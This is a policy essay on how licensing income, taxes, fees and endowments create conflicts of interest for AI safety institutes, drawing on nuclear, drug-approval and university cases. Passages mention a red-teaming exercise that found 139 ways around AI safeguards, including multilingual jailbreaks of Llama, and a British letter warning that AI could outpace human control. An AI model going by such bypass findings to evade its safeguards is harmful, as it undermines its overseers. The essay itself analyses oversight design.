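Many AI developers publish a model's weights under a licence that forbids harmful uses, such as deceiving people or writing malicious software. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. About 650,000 had a licence, and 12.1 per cent of those had such restrictions. The researchers support these licences but describe tools for tracking whether users obey them as "severely lacking". Existing software can often detect that a program contains a model, but not what somebody is doing with it.

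Licence terms often disappear when developers build a model into another product. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects. Licences written for AI models commonly require such projects to pass on the original terms, but only 0.4 per cent of the projects did. Most replaced them with an ordinary open-source licence that permits almost anything, so people who used those projects might never learn of the restrictions.

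A restriction is unlikely to influence users who never see it. The 99.6 per cent figure does not show how many developers misused a model, though, because a harmless translation program may omit the terms out of carelessness and a criminal can copy them faithfully. Jewitt and colleagues thought that convenience and limited awareness explained much of the problem, and that a better choice of licence could fix 86 per cent of the conflicts they found between a model's terms and a project's.

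A court might not enforce a license's restrictions on use. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) found that developers had suspended some accounts but that none had sought damages or a court order over forbidden uses. They had clear opportunities to do so. For example, the usual terms of the image generator Stable Diffusion prohibited making sexual images of people without their consent, but many users made them anyway. San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer, sued companies behind websites that made such images with openly available models.

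Henderson and Lemley suspect that developers hold back partly because they might lose in court. A copyright licence works only if the owner has a copyright, and model weights probably don't qualify for one. A contract could still bind the person who accepted it, but not someone else who later obtained a copy of the weights. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly. Two years later, an interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) said these licences could create a "false sense of security" because courts had not tested them properly. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) adds that developers forbid different things and reveal little about how they enforce their rules.

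Meta's public terms for its Llama model forbade military use, but researchers linked to the Chinese military adapted an early version into a tool for processing intelligence (The Decoder, *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*). Within days of that news in November 2024, Meta gave American military contractors permission to use Llama (Fortune, 2024). The case is little evidence about the effect of royalties, because Meta had political and strategic reasons for the change and gave the model away to most users, but it does show that an owner can quickly lift its own restriction for a favoured user.

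A safety body that relied on such a licence could earn money from a dangerous model and truthfully say that it had prohibited misuse, even if the licence had not prevented any misuse. It would have much more control if it kept the weights on its own computers, because it could monitor how customers used the model and cut off any who misused it.

### Access to models in the "CERN for AI" plan

The three release stages in the "CERN for AI" plan would give the institution very different amounts of control. It could not take back an openly released model. If it licensed the weights of a riskier model to companies, it would have to rely on their security and its contracts, because cancelling a licence does not erase the copies. If it ran a model on its own machines and sold access, it could block a customer or switch the model off within minutes.

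Selling access therefore answers many of the objections to use-restricted licences. But the Centre for Future Generations says this stage could bring in more money than the programmes need, with member countries sharing the benefits. If it did, members would have the most to lose from a halt in sales at the same stage that the institution had the most power to impose one.

The blueprint offers a better time to restrict dangerous capabilities. Each programme would begin with a three-month trial, after which the leaders would decide how secure it had to be. They could also decide then that some capabilities were too dangerous to build or sell, before any company had paid for the programme or any government was counting on its profits.

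### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar conflict without depending on sales. From 1954 it had to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power. Congress paid for most of its work, and the licences it gave power companies were permits to build and run plants, not rights to an invention.

In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser at the commission, suggested that it stop accepting a type of reactor containment. The design used water or ice to condense steam after an accident, which allowed a smaller and cheaper building, but Hanauer doubted that the savings justified the safety disadvantages. Joseph Hendrie, a senior licensing official, found the idea attractive in some ways but rejected it, because the industry and the commission's own staff had widely accepted the design and a reversal at that time "could well be the end of nuclear power".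 A reversal would also have raised doubts about plants already running.

Hendrie's reply is unusually direct evidence that an official considered an industry's survival when deciding on a restriction. The commission had no royalties to lose, but its duty to promote nuclear power and its earlier approvals were enough to make a ban look unacceptable. A safety body that must also help its country's AI industry could face the same pressure, even if it were funded entirely by taxes.

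Congress split the commission in 1974, after years of criticism that it could not do both jobs well. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled safety, while a separate agency took over research and development. The new regulator required changes to some of the plants Hanauer had worried about, but let them keep operating. It no longer had a duty to promote the industry, but closing plants that people already relied on was still costly. A safety body should therefore decide on restrictions before a product has many users.

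### The Mythos releases

The AI company Anthropic made two decisions in 2026 that tested restraint under much stronger commercial pressure. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company offered the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems. Carvão (2026) reports in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* that Anthropic backed the programme with $100 million in credits for using the model. Partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft.

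Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, though the programme also advertised the model to some of the world's largest software buyers. The company never promised to keep such capabilities private permanently. In an April statement quoted by WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but eventually wanted customers to use models of that class "at scale".

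After a two-month wait, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June. The model is in the same class as Mythos, which the company had at first judged too dangerous to release, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Anthropic warned that Fable 5 could cause "serious damage" without safeguards, as Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Filters therefore checked users' requests, and those about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology went to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic gave only approved partners access to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards.

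Staged access may have worked properly here. Anthropic sold the ordinary abilities once it had a way to block the dangerous ones, and it continued to limit who could use the dangerous ones. Alternatively, the prospect of revenue may have led the company to accept imperfect filters sooner than it otherwise would have. The dates fit both explanations. Results from tests of the filters before the release would help show which is right, especially alongside a record of who chose the release date and what test result would have postponed it.

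The filters also covered some requests that threatened Anthropic's business. *Behold Mythos!* lists distillation, the use of a model's answers to train another model, among the blocked subjects. Blocking distillation can stop somebody from copying the model without its safeguards, but it also hinders competitors. When a safety body announces a restriction, outsiders should check whether it also protects the body's market.

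The power to stop a sale need not belong to the organisation that profits from it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, American export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and the company restored it for some organisations after the government agreed. Officials may have had political motives, but they did not depend on the model's sales.

Anthropic depends on selling its models, so it had far more to lose from restraint than a mainly tax-funded institute would. It still held back for a time, which is mildly reassuring. But Anthropic could block cyber requests and still sell Fable 5 for other uses, just as the Broad Institute could forbid gene drives and still license crop research. A safety institute that builds a tool for breaking into computer systems has no harmless part it could sell separately. If a security company offers £10 million a year for the tool, the institute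 can only restrict who can buy it or refuse the money.

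## Comparing licensing income with taxes, fees and donations

A safety body that gives up licensing income must find the money elsewhere or do less work. Taxes, fees and donations also come from people or organizations that may dislike its findings, though they may object to different ones.

| Source | Who can withdraw it | How fast | Findings that put it at risk | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
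| Yearly state grant | Ministers and the legislature | At the next budget, though new orders can come in a day | Those that embarrass the government or companies it favours | Budget cuts yes, private pressure no |
| Compulsory industry fee | The legislature | When the law comes up for renewal | Strict or slow decisions that annoy the whole industry | Usually |
| Donation | The donor | When the grant ends | Anything the donor dislikes | Rarely, because the donor need not explain |
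| Irrevocable endowment | Nobody, though bad investments can shrink it | Not applicable | Few, once the money has arrived | Not applicable |
| Royalty from one company | The company and its customers | As soon as sales fall or the contract allows | Faults in the licensed product or its market | Rarely, because accounts seldom name the payer |

### Pressure from public funders

Tax funding does not prevent pressure to hide results. For *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (2021), McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues contacted 208 researchers who had published trials of ways to improve people's diet, exercise, sexual health, or use of tobacco, alcohol and drugs. Ninety-eight answered questions about how their trial's funder had behaved, and 18 of them reported at least one of seven kinds of pressure, such as a request to change the conclusions or a delay until after an election. The most common,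 reported by nine, was reluctance to publish results that the funder considered unfavourable.

Nine of the 18 authors who reported pressure had money from government agencies whose main job is not research, such as ministries and local councils. They made up 28 per cent of authors with that kind of funding. Another five had money from state research funding agencies, and they made up 19 per cent of authors with that kind. The other four had several funders or had named none. No author funded only by industry or philanthropy reported pressure.

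The survey does not show that companies put less pressure on authors than ministries do, because the differences between funders were not statistically reliable and few of the authors had industry money. If ten did, and each faced the average 18 per cent risk, there would be about a one in seven chance that none of them came under pressure. The survey also began with published trials, so it missed any that a funder had stopped completely. McCrabb and colleagues calculated that the overall rate could be as low as 9 per cent or as high as 59, depending on what happened to the authors who didn't reply.

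The survey can be roughly compared with industry on one question. Three of the 98 authors (3 per cent) said a funder had asked them to leave out unfavourable findings. In Tereskerz and colleagues' survey of industry-funded medical trials, sponsors had asked 4 per cent of researchers to withhold results. The two surveys used different wording and covered different fields, but they give no reason to think that public money comes with much less pressure.

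The type of public funder may matter more. A health department that pays for an anti-smoking programme looks bad if a trial finds the programme useless, while a research council has no programme to defend. A safety body inside a ministry that also promotes AI is more like the health department. McCrabb and colleagues also cite a survey of Australian ecologists and conservation scientists in which 34 per cent of those in government and 30 per cent of those in industry reported suppression, mostly of internal communication and contact with the media, compared with 5 per cent of those at universities. The problem also occurs outside health. A British department did not publish a 2001 fire test in which cladding like that later used on Grenfell Tower burned violently.

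### The American centre

NIST, which houses the American AI centre, has already held back a negative safety finding. In October 2024, NIST and the company Humane Intelligence ran a two-day exercise at a conference in Virginia, in which about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. For example, Meta's Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when users asked in Russian or Gujarati.

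The researchers wrote a report, but NIST never published it. One of them complained publicly in *unofficial publication* (2025). Several people told the magazine WIRED that NIST had wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST declined to comment, so the claim about its motive depends on their accounts. The exercise is still more relevant to the question than anything in the university surveys, because a public body with no known licence fee at stake did not release a finished report on the failure of AI safeguards.

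Seven months after the exercise, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute, first announced 19 months earlier, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been presented as national security measures. The centre would be industry's main contact in government for testing, assess foreign AI systems, and help guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

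The new centre kept the job of testing models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and it has since published assessments of Chinese models. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, therefore overstates the change by describing it as the dismantling of the institute and a complete shift of mission from safety to deregulation. But because the centre has orders to help American companies and examine foreign ones, it has less reason to publish bad news about American companies.

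The centre has become weaker since then. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST took over temporarily. By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried the same agency story.

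The government did all this without abolishing the centre's budget, so its accounts alone would have shown a small, fairly steady grant. A company that stops paying a royalty can leave a safety body with less money, but it cannot appoint the director or rewrite the mission.

### The British institute's letter

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a tax-funded body can deliver alarming news. In a letter dated 29 November 2026, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, reported "significant limitations" in current safety methods. They also told the prime minister, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times quotes them as writing that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

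Prime Minister Burnham read the letter's main conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon. About ten minutes before it went online, the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a plan for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The letter suited the prime minister because its warning that AI was becoming hard to control was a strong argument for both plans.

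The directors may have persuaded Burnham rather than written what he wanted to hear, since he had been talking to the institute in the days before the letter. The letter is good evidence that the institute can criticise the whole industry's safety methods when ministers agree, but it is little guide to what would happen if they didn't. A harder test would be a report that a chatbot in a government service was unsafe, or a severe finding about OpenAI or Anthropic while the government was relying on their credits for its new biosecurity laboratory.

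Leaders of tax-funded bodies can also have commercial conflicts of interest, whether or not the body earns licensing income. Matt Clifford chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends British public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In 2026 he accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what assessment the government had made before allowing it, and whether some conflicts were too serious for a chair to manage by staying out of particular decisions.

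### Fees for drug approval in the United States

The FDA is the best-studied example of an agency that collects industry fees. Under a 1992 law, a company pays the agency when it applies for approval of a new drug, and the agency promises to decide most applications by a deadline, usually ten months, or six for priority drugs. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the agency negotiates new targets with the industry.

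These fees differ from royalties in two ways. The company must pay whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency loses no money by rejecting it, and no company can take its business to another regulator. If fees influence decisions, they probably do so through the terms the industry negotiates rather than through the agency's fear of losing a customer.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in 2008 by looking at when the FDA made its decisions. After the law took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later needing the agency's most serious warning, compared with drugs it approved at other times. Companies withdraw few drugs, so these estimates are very imprecise. The first could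 plausibly be as low as 1.3 or as high as 28.

FDA staff disputed the data and found no reliable difference when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter's team corrected some errors and replied that the association remained. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs the agency had approved just before a deadline.

The disagreement about cause is harder to settle. Reviewers may have approved doubtful drugs because time was running out. But simple applications take less time, so drugs still under review near a deadline would tend to be riskier anyway. The bunching shows that deadlines affected when reviewers decided, but not that they made the decisions worse.

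Results for the whole system are more reassuring. Government auditors at GAO reported in 2002 that companies had withdrawn 3.1 per cent of new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5 per cent of those approved in the eight years after, a small increase. The fees also paid for more reviewers, and patients got drugs sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most 56,000.

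For an AI safety body, a compulsory testing fee would put less pressure on any single report than a royalty does, because no developer could stop paying over a result it disliked. The danger is that developers could negotiate short testing times. With a limit of two weeks per model, for example, testers would miss faults that they might have found in two months, even if nobody suppressed any findings. A voluntary fee would be much worse, because a developer could choose whichever tester was easiest to satisfy.

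### Donations and endowments

A donor who dislikes a report can decline to renew a grant without giving a reason. An endowment removes that power, because the institution is funded by returns on money it already owns. Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, proposes a $250 million endowment for a new institution to study how to govern AI. The endowment would yield about $12 million a year, enough for 14 resident scholars and a programme for visitors. Much of the money would come from leading AI companies, but donors would have no seats on the board, no veto and no right to take the money back. The trustees' terms would end at different times, so that nobody could replace them all at once.

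An annual payout of $12 million from $250 million is 4.8 per cent. With inflation at 2.5 per cent, the institution would have to earn a little over 7 per cent a year on its investments, before costs, to keep its spending power. At the same payout rate, replacing the American centre's $10 million budget would take about $210 million, and replacing the British institute's £66 million would take nearly £1.4 billion. Few governments would set aside that much for one body. A large AI company could, but its rivals might not trust the resulting institution, whatever its rules.

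Wallsten's institution would be cheap because it would not test models. He argues that it needs no access to them, and he wants to avoid depending on companies' goodwill. A testing body would find this dependence harder to avoid. Even with an endowment to protect its salaries, it would depend just as much on companies for access to their models.

Such an institution would be most at risk before its endowment exists. Wallsten would start with a small founding sum and raise the rest during the first two years, using early research to show prospective donors what the institution could do. Those donors include the companies it would study, so for two years its researchers would have a stronger financial reason to please AI companies than researchers at many institutes with licences. Raising the whole sum before hiring anyone would avoid this, though donors might give less to an institution with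 nothing to show.

The endowment's investments can also create a conflict of interest. If an AI company donated its own shares and the trustees kept them, a damaging report about the company could reduce the institution's income. A stock index fund would create the same problem to a lesser degree, because AI companies make up a large part of the market.

Secure funding also does not protect an institution from a hostile host organization. Wallsten gives the example of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied the long-term dangers of AI. It had grants worth millions of pounds, but the faculty that housed it stopped it from raising more money in 2020, declined to renew staff contracts in 2023 and closed it in 2024. The institute blamed administrative friction, while other accounts mention controversies about its director. Wallsten concludes that a new institution should be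 a separate organization with its own board.

Endowments also carry risks, because no funder can stop an endowed institution from spending decades on unimportant questions or publishing careless accusations. Wallsten proposes that outsiders review the institution's usefulness, and that it be closed or redesigned if it has influenced no decision after five years. But whoever has the power to close or redesign it could misuse that power after an unwelcome report.

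### Work that licences would not pay for

Besides its effect on honesty, licensing income can change which safety work gets done. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why with a simple economic model of tests of AI systems. Better tests help regulators, customers and the public, but the seller collects only a fraction of that value and so stops investing in them too soon.

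Suppose a better set of tests would cost £1 million and be worth £3 million to society, but a seller could collect only a fifth of that value. The seller would earn £600,000 in income, leaving a loss of £400,000. A body that judged projects by their licensing income would therefore not build the tests, but a tax-funded body could. Esposito and Zhang conclude that testing needs steady public or quasi-public investment, especially as the most useful questions become harder and more expensive to write.

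Selling tests can also make them less accurate. In the model, a question becomes less useful as developers learn to predict it, because a high score then reflects preparation as much as ability. A body that licensed its secret questions to many developers would earn more from them, but the questions would become a worse measure of ability. Licensing the software that runs the tests would do far less harm.

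### When a second source protects a safety body

The best argument for some licensing income is that a body with only one funder can do nothing if that funder turns hostile. Wallsten makes this point about concentrated funding in general, and prefers to combine several sources, each with its own legal protections. Licences could be one of those sources. If a new government cut a body's grant in retaliation for a report, royalties from elsewhere would keep some of its researchers employed.

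How well licensing income protects a body from grant cuts depends on whether the body has already spent it. The institute in the earlier example has a grant of £80 million and keeps £14 million from licences. If ministers cut the grant by a quarter, its budget would fall by 21 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if it had no licence income. That is a small benefit for a serious conflict of interest. But if the institute had saved its licence income for three years instead of hiring more staff, it would have £42 million in reserve, enough to replace the lost £20 million a year for about two years.

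The body must also have a legal right to keep the income and choose its own work. Royalties would not have saved the US AI Safety Institute, because it belonged to a government department that could rename it and give it new orders. A hostile ministry could also cut a body's grant by a pound for every pound of royalties. Licensing income therefore gives the most protection to the bodies that need it least, which are those with their own board and a mission set in law.

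The conflict of interest also depends on who pays. If the same £14 million came from 100 licensees in equal shares, each would provide £140,000 a year, and losing one would reduce the institute's budget by only 0.15 per cent. Having many licensees is not enough, though, if they all license the same faulty tool. If they made televisions, as many of ETRI's licensees do, the institute would lose no licensing income by publishing a report on AI agents. It matters more that the licensees work outside the field the institute judges than that there are many of them, but the argument for mixed funding is convincing only when both are true.

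Few specialised safety bodies could meet these conditions, because their inventions are mostly tests, monitors and safeguards for AI, and the likely buyers are the companies whose systems they examine. A safety team inside a large laboratory such as ETRI may benefit from the laboratory's patents in other fields, if the laboratory lets it use the income.

Income from licensees in the same industry may also fail to protect a public institution from its government. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute. A government that can do this can also ask companies not to renew a licence, so an institution could lose its grant and its royalties at the same time.

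At Wallsten's rate of spending, an endowment of about £290 million would provide the institute in the worked example with the same £14 million a year. Ministers who want the institute to have a second source of income can compare that one-off cost with the value of the findings that its licences put at risk.

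## Designing the safeguards

A founder can remove most of a safety body's financial stake in its licences by sending the licensing income elsewhere. The inventors' royalties and the choice of who tests the body's own inventions need separate rules. The best evidence on testing comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India, in which a package of reforms cut false reports by 80 per cent. Most of the other safeguards come from universities or from untested proposals.

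### Whether to charge for licences

The simplest safeguard is to charge nothing for licences. The institute in the worked example would give up £14 million a year, or 15 per cent of its budget, and ministers would have to raise its grant from £80 million to £94 million to keep the same staff. It could still patent a dangerous tool and license it free of charge on strict conditions.

Apart from the cost, the main objection is fairness. A cloud company that can afford £12 million a year for a monitoring tool would get it for nothing, even though taxpayers funded the research.

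One compromise is to charge only what it costs to run the licence. If a £200,000 fee pays for £200,000 of inspections and legal work, the institute loses both the fee and the expense when the licensee leaves, so it has almost no financial reason to keep the licensee. Another is to charge normal prices only for inventions in fields the institute doesn't judge. Few specialised safety bodies will have many such inventions, so free or cost-only licences are the better default for them. A founder who wants more income than these licences provide has to decide who should receive it.

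### Where the money goes

Holding back a finding is a much more serious failure for a safety body than patenting a little less. This weakens the argument for letting the body keep its royalties, which is that staff will put more effort into patents and licences if their own laboratory benefits. Congress accepted that argument for American government laboratories in 1986.

The worked example can be recalculated for three other arrangements. In each, ministers adjust the fixed grant so that the institute starts with the same £94 million. The finding still has a 50 per cent chance of ending the cloud company's £12 million annual royalty for three years, so the total expected loss is always £18 million, and the arrangements change only who bears it.

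| Who gets the royalty after the inventors' 30 per cent | Institute's expected loss | Inventors' expected loss (all six) | Treasury's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute, as before | £12.6 million | £5.4 million | None |
| The treasury | None | £5.4 million | £12.6 million |
| A trust that pays the institute a ten-year average | £12.6 million, over about 12 years | £5.4 million | None |
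| The institute, up to £2 million a year from any one payer, and the treasury above that | £3 million | £5.4 million | £9.6 million |

The trust would spread out the institute's losses without reducing them. It would collect the royalties and pay the institute each year the average of the previous ten years' receipts. If the licence ended, the institute would eventually lose the full £25.2 million, but never more than about £2.5 million in one year. A director who left after five years would see less than a third of the loss. This makes a sudden crisis unlikely and gives the institute time to adjust. To reduce the expected loss to zero, the trust would have to spend the royalties on something else, such as research by other organisations.

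The £2 million limit also means the institute would have no reason to soften a report to keep a few customers. Its share of the cloud company's royalty is £8.4 million, so sales could fall by three quarters before the institute lost anything.

#### What remains when the treasury takes the royalties

The treasury arrangement reduces the institute's loss to zero only if the grant doesn't depend on the royalties. Suppose finance officials informally cut the grant by 50p for every pound of royalties lost. The institute's expected loss would then be £6.3 million, and this loss would not appear in any licence contract. Ministers should therefore fix the grant for several years at a time and say publicly that licence receipts will not affect it.

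The inventors would still have £900,000 each at stake. They and their managers would also have reputations to protect, because a successful tool brings promotions, invitations and praise from ministers. A report that the tool misses most attacks would embarrass them even if nobody had ever paid to use it.

Ministers would also have an interest in the licence. The £12.6 million is trivial in a national budget, but a minister who has presented the licence as proof that public research pays may not want to lose it. The interest is stronger if the money goes to the ministry that oversees the institute, where £8.4 million a year matters more, so sending it to the general treasury is safer.

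### Limits on how much the body depends on a payer

Other professions already limit how much an auditor may earn from one client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes rules for private auditors of leading AI companies, reports that the usual limit is 10 or 15 per cent of an auditing firm's annual fees. It suggests that AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few leading AI companies to audit.

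For a public body with licences, even a limit of 10 per cent of the budget is too high. The institute's share of the cloud company's royalty is about 9 per cent of its budget, so it would fall within that limit, yet losing it would remove 45 per cent of the money the director can cut quickly. It makes more sense to set the limit as a share of that flexible money. A tenth of it is about £1.9 million, close to the £2 million limit in the table.

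Because many licensees may use the same faulty tool, the founder should also limit the income from any one product, and the total from all licences. Sending any excess to the treasury automatically would answer the main argument against strict limits, which is that the body may turn down useful deals to stay below them. The limits should include free computing and other payments in kind, or a company could replace part of its royalty with computing credits.

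#### Shares in companies the body judges

A ban on taking shares in place of a licence fee may prevent some spin-offs from starting, because they often cannot afford the fee. But a safety body that holds shares has a financial interest in everything the company sells.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit. Other team members could hold shares if they disclosed them, because so many AI experts own some that a complete ban could leave too few auditors. A complete ban on an institution's own holdings would not reduce the supply of auditors, so it is easier to justify.

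A spin-off could promise the institute a fixed fee, payable after three years, instead of shares. The institute would then want the company to survive that long, but would gain nothing more if the company's value rose tenfold. If the founder insists on taking shares, an outside trustee should hold them and sell them on dates set in advance, so that nobody at the institute could delay a report until after a sale.

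### Terms of the licence

Non-exclusive licences make the institute less dependent on any single licensee. They help most when a fault is in one company's version of a tool, because customers may move to another licensee.

Some companies will still insist on an exclusive licence. The institute could offer them exclusive rights for one use and a short period, for example in hospitals for two years, while others license the tool for everything else.

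Every licence should allow the institute to test the product, publish what it finds and suspend dangerous uses. It should also require the licensee to tell its customers about a serious fault. Government lawyers or another outside body should have the power to enforce these conditions, because an institute that depends on the royalties will be reluctant to sue its licensee. This is another reason to send the royalties to the treasury, because the institute can then report a violation without reducing its own income.

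### Keeping royalties away from evaluators

None of the arrangements in the table reduces the inventors' £5.4 million. American and Korean rules guarantee inventors a share of royalties, so a founder may be unable to abolish that share. The founder can still bar royalty recipients from testing the invention, managing the test or approving the report. The same rule should cover managers whose bonuses depend on licensing targets.

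The inventors often understand the tool best, so they could explain how it works and correct factual errors in a draft, but other people should choose the tests and write the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similarly narrow role for auditors who recently worked for an AI company, when the field is too small to require a long waiting period.

A fixed award is a neater solution where the law allows it. The institute could pay each inventor £50,000 when it obtains the patent and nothing afterwards, so a later report would not cost the inventors any money. However, they would have less reason to help a licensee improve the product, which royalties are partly meant to encourage.

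Evaluators without royalties may still want to protect colleagues who have them. For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 leaders and members of research ethics boards at 34 American institutions. One co-chair compared a meeting with a researcher to a locker room, because the men on the board were so friendly with him. A tester in the worked example would know that an unwelcome report could cost each of six colleagues £1.8 million over three years.

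#### Recusal

Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest stays out of the decision. Klitzman found that board members often judged for themselves whether they needed to withdraw, and that some stayed for part of the discussion. An earlier survey he cites found that 36 per cent of members had financial ties to industry, and about 23 per cent of those with a conflict never told the board. A safety body should therefore have someone other than the conflicted member decide who must withdraw, using a list of financial interests that staff keep up to date.

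Recusing individual board members cannot remove a conflict of interest that belongs to the whole institution. One of Klitzman's interviewees described researchers who wanted to study whether a university's lower-paid employees had the same access to health care as its higher-paid ones. The university's leaders refused, citing the confidentiality of health records. The interviewee thought the leaders had a conflict of interest because the study might have embarrassed the university.

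Britain's research agency ARIA tried recusal for its chair, Matt Clifford, who had taken a job at Anthropic. The science minister, McDonald (2026), told a Commons committee that officials learned of the plan on 31 July. In August they agreed that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and not use ARIA's information to help it. The job became public on 2 September, and the committee's chair objected two days later. On 6 September Clifford decided to resign.

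Clifford said he did not want the job to distract from ARIA's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026) adds that ARIA holds a commercial licence with Anthropic, so the chair would have worked for one of the agency's suppliers. Anthropic said he had taken no part in those commercial discussions and could not see them, and nobody has accused him of acting improperly.

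McDonald agreed that Clifford would stay until 6 November under stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time, and had to report to the ministry every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. The ban on partnerships was the more important change because, under recusal alone, Clifford's colleagues could still have made a deal with their chair's employer and might have found it awkward to refuse.

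The committee's chair had asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. McDonald did not name one in reply, but announced a review of how the ministry manages conflicts. A founder should settle this question in advance, for example by barring anyone who would have to recuse themselves from more than a tenth of the board's business. A senior job at an AI company would almost certainly put the chair of a body that deals mainly with AI over that limit.

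Recusal did not satisfy Parliament in this case. The case doesn't establish whether recusal would have protected ARIA's decisions, because the original arrangement ended within days of becoming public. It also concerned one person's job rather than licensing income, so it is more useful for choosing a chair than for managing royalties.

### A duty to publish by a deadline

The Health Effects Institute publishes every study it funds, whatever the result. A safety body needs a publication deadline as well as this rule, because each month's delay is worth £700,000 to the institute in the worked example. Sixty days would be reasonable, and the period should start on a date that staff set before testing begins. If it started when testing ended, staff could avoid the deadline by never declaring the tests finished.

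*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable plan for outside evaluators of AI. Before testing, evaluators would record the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion, and they would explain any later changes. If a company refused to provide something they needed, they could report that the evidence was insufficient, so the company could no longer pass by refusing.

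A deadline may lead to a hurried report that is wrong or dangerous. Companies should have a chance to correct factual errors, and Brundage and colleagues propose keeping a record of the companies' objections so that readers can see what changed. If the tests take longer than planned, the institute could publish a short notice on the due date with the results so far and a new date.

The exception for details that would help attackers should cover how to carry out an attack, but the result should stay public. In the worked example, the institute could report that the monitoring tool misses many attacks of a certain kind without publishing the attacks themselves. Under a similar proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, the evaluated company and an oversight body would get the full report, while the public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits.

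Someone outside the institute and the licensee should approve each exception, which should expire after a few months unless that person renews it. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. A similar delay may be sensible here, but it would bring the institute £2.1 million in royalties if it kept the money. The institute should have less say in granting a delay the more it earns from it.

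### Who tests the body's own inventions

In 2005, Ross McKinney and David Korn debated whether a university should run clinical trials of drugs and devices it owns. Both thought a flat ban would be a mistake, but they disagreed about what should happen in the ordinary case.

McKinney would let the owner run the trial if a review board from outside the university supervised it. He also wanted an independent group to monitor safety and a committee to make sure the researchers submitted all meaningful results for publication. He argued that inventors have the strongest motivation to develop a treatment, so sending every trial elsewhere would slow progress for a small gain in safety. He acknowledged that commercial review boards also have a conflict, because they depend on pleasing the companies that pay them.

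Korn defended the position of an Association of American Medical Colleges task force that the owner should normally not run the trial, but could do so in compelling circumstances, such as when nobody else had the necessary skills or equipment. He thought McKinney's plan was unworkable because outsiders would have to be deeply involved in the research to supervise it properly. He added that the public could not see the plan's safeguards operating, and that they seemed designed mainly to protect the university's money.

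Neither offered data on how owners behave. Duke later withheld new evidence of errors from its own outside reviewers, which supports Korn's concern about supervision. But his exception has a weakness, because the task force let each institution decide what counted as compelling, and a safety body will often believe it has unique expertise.

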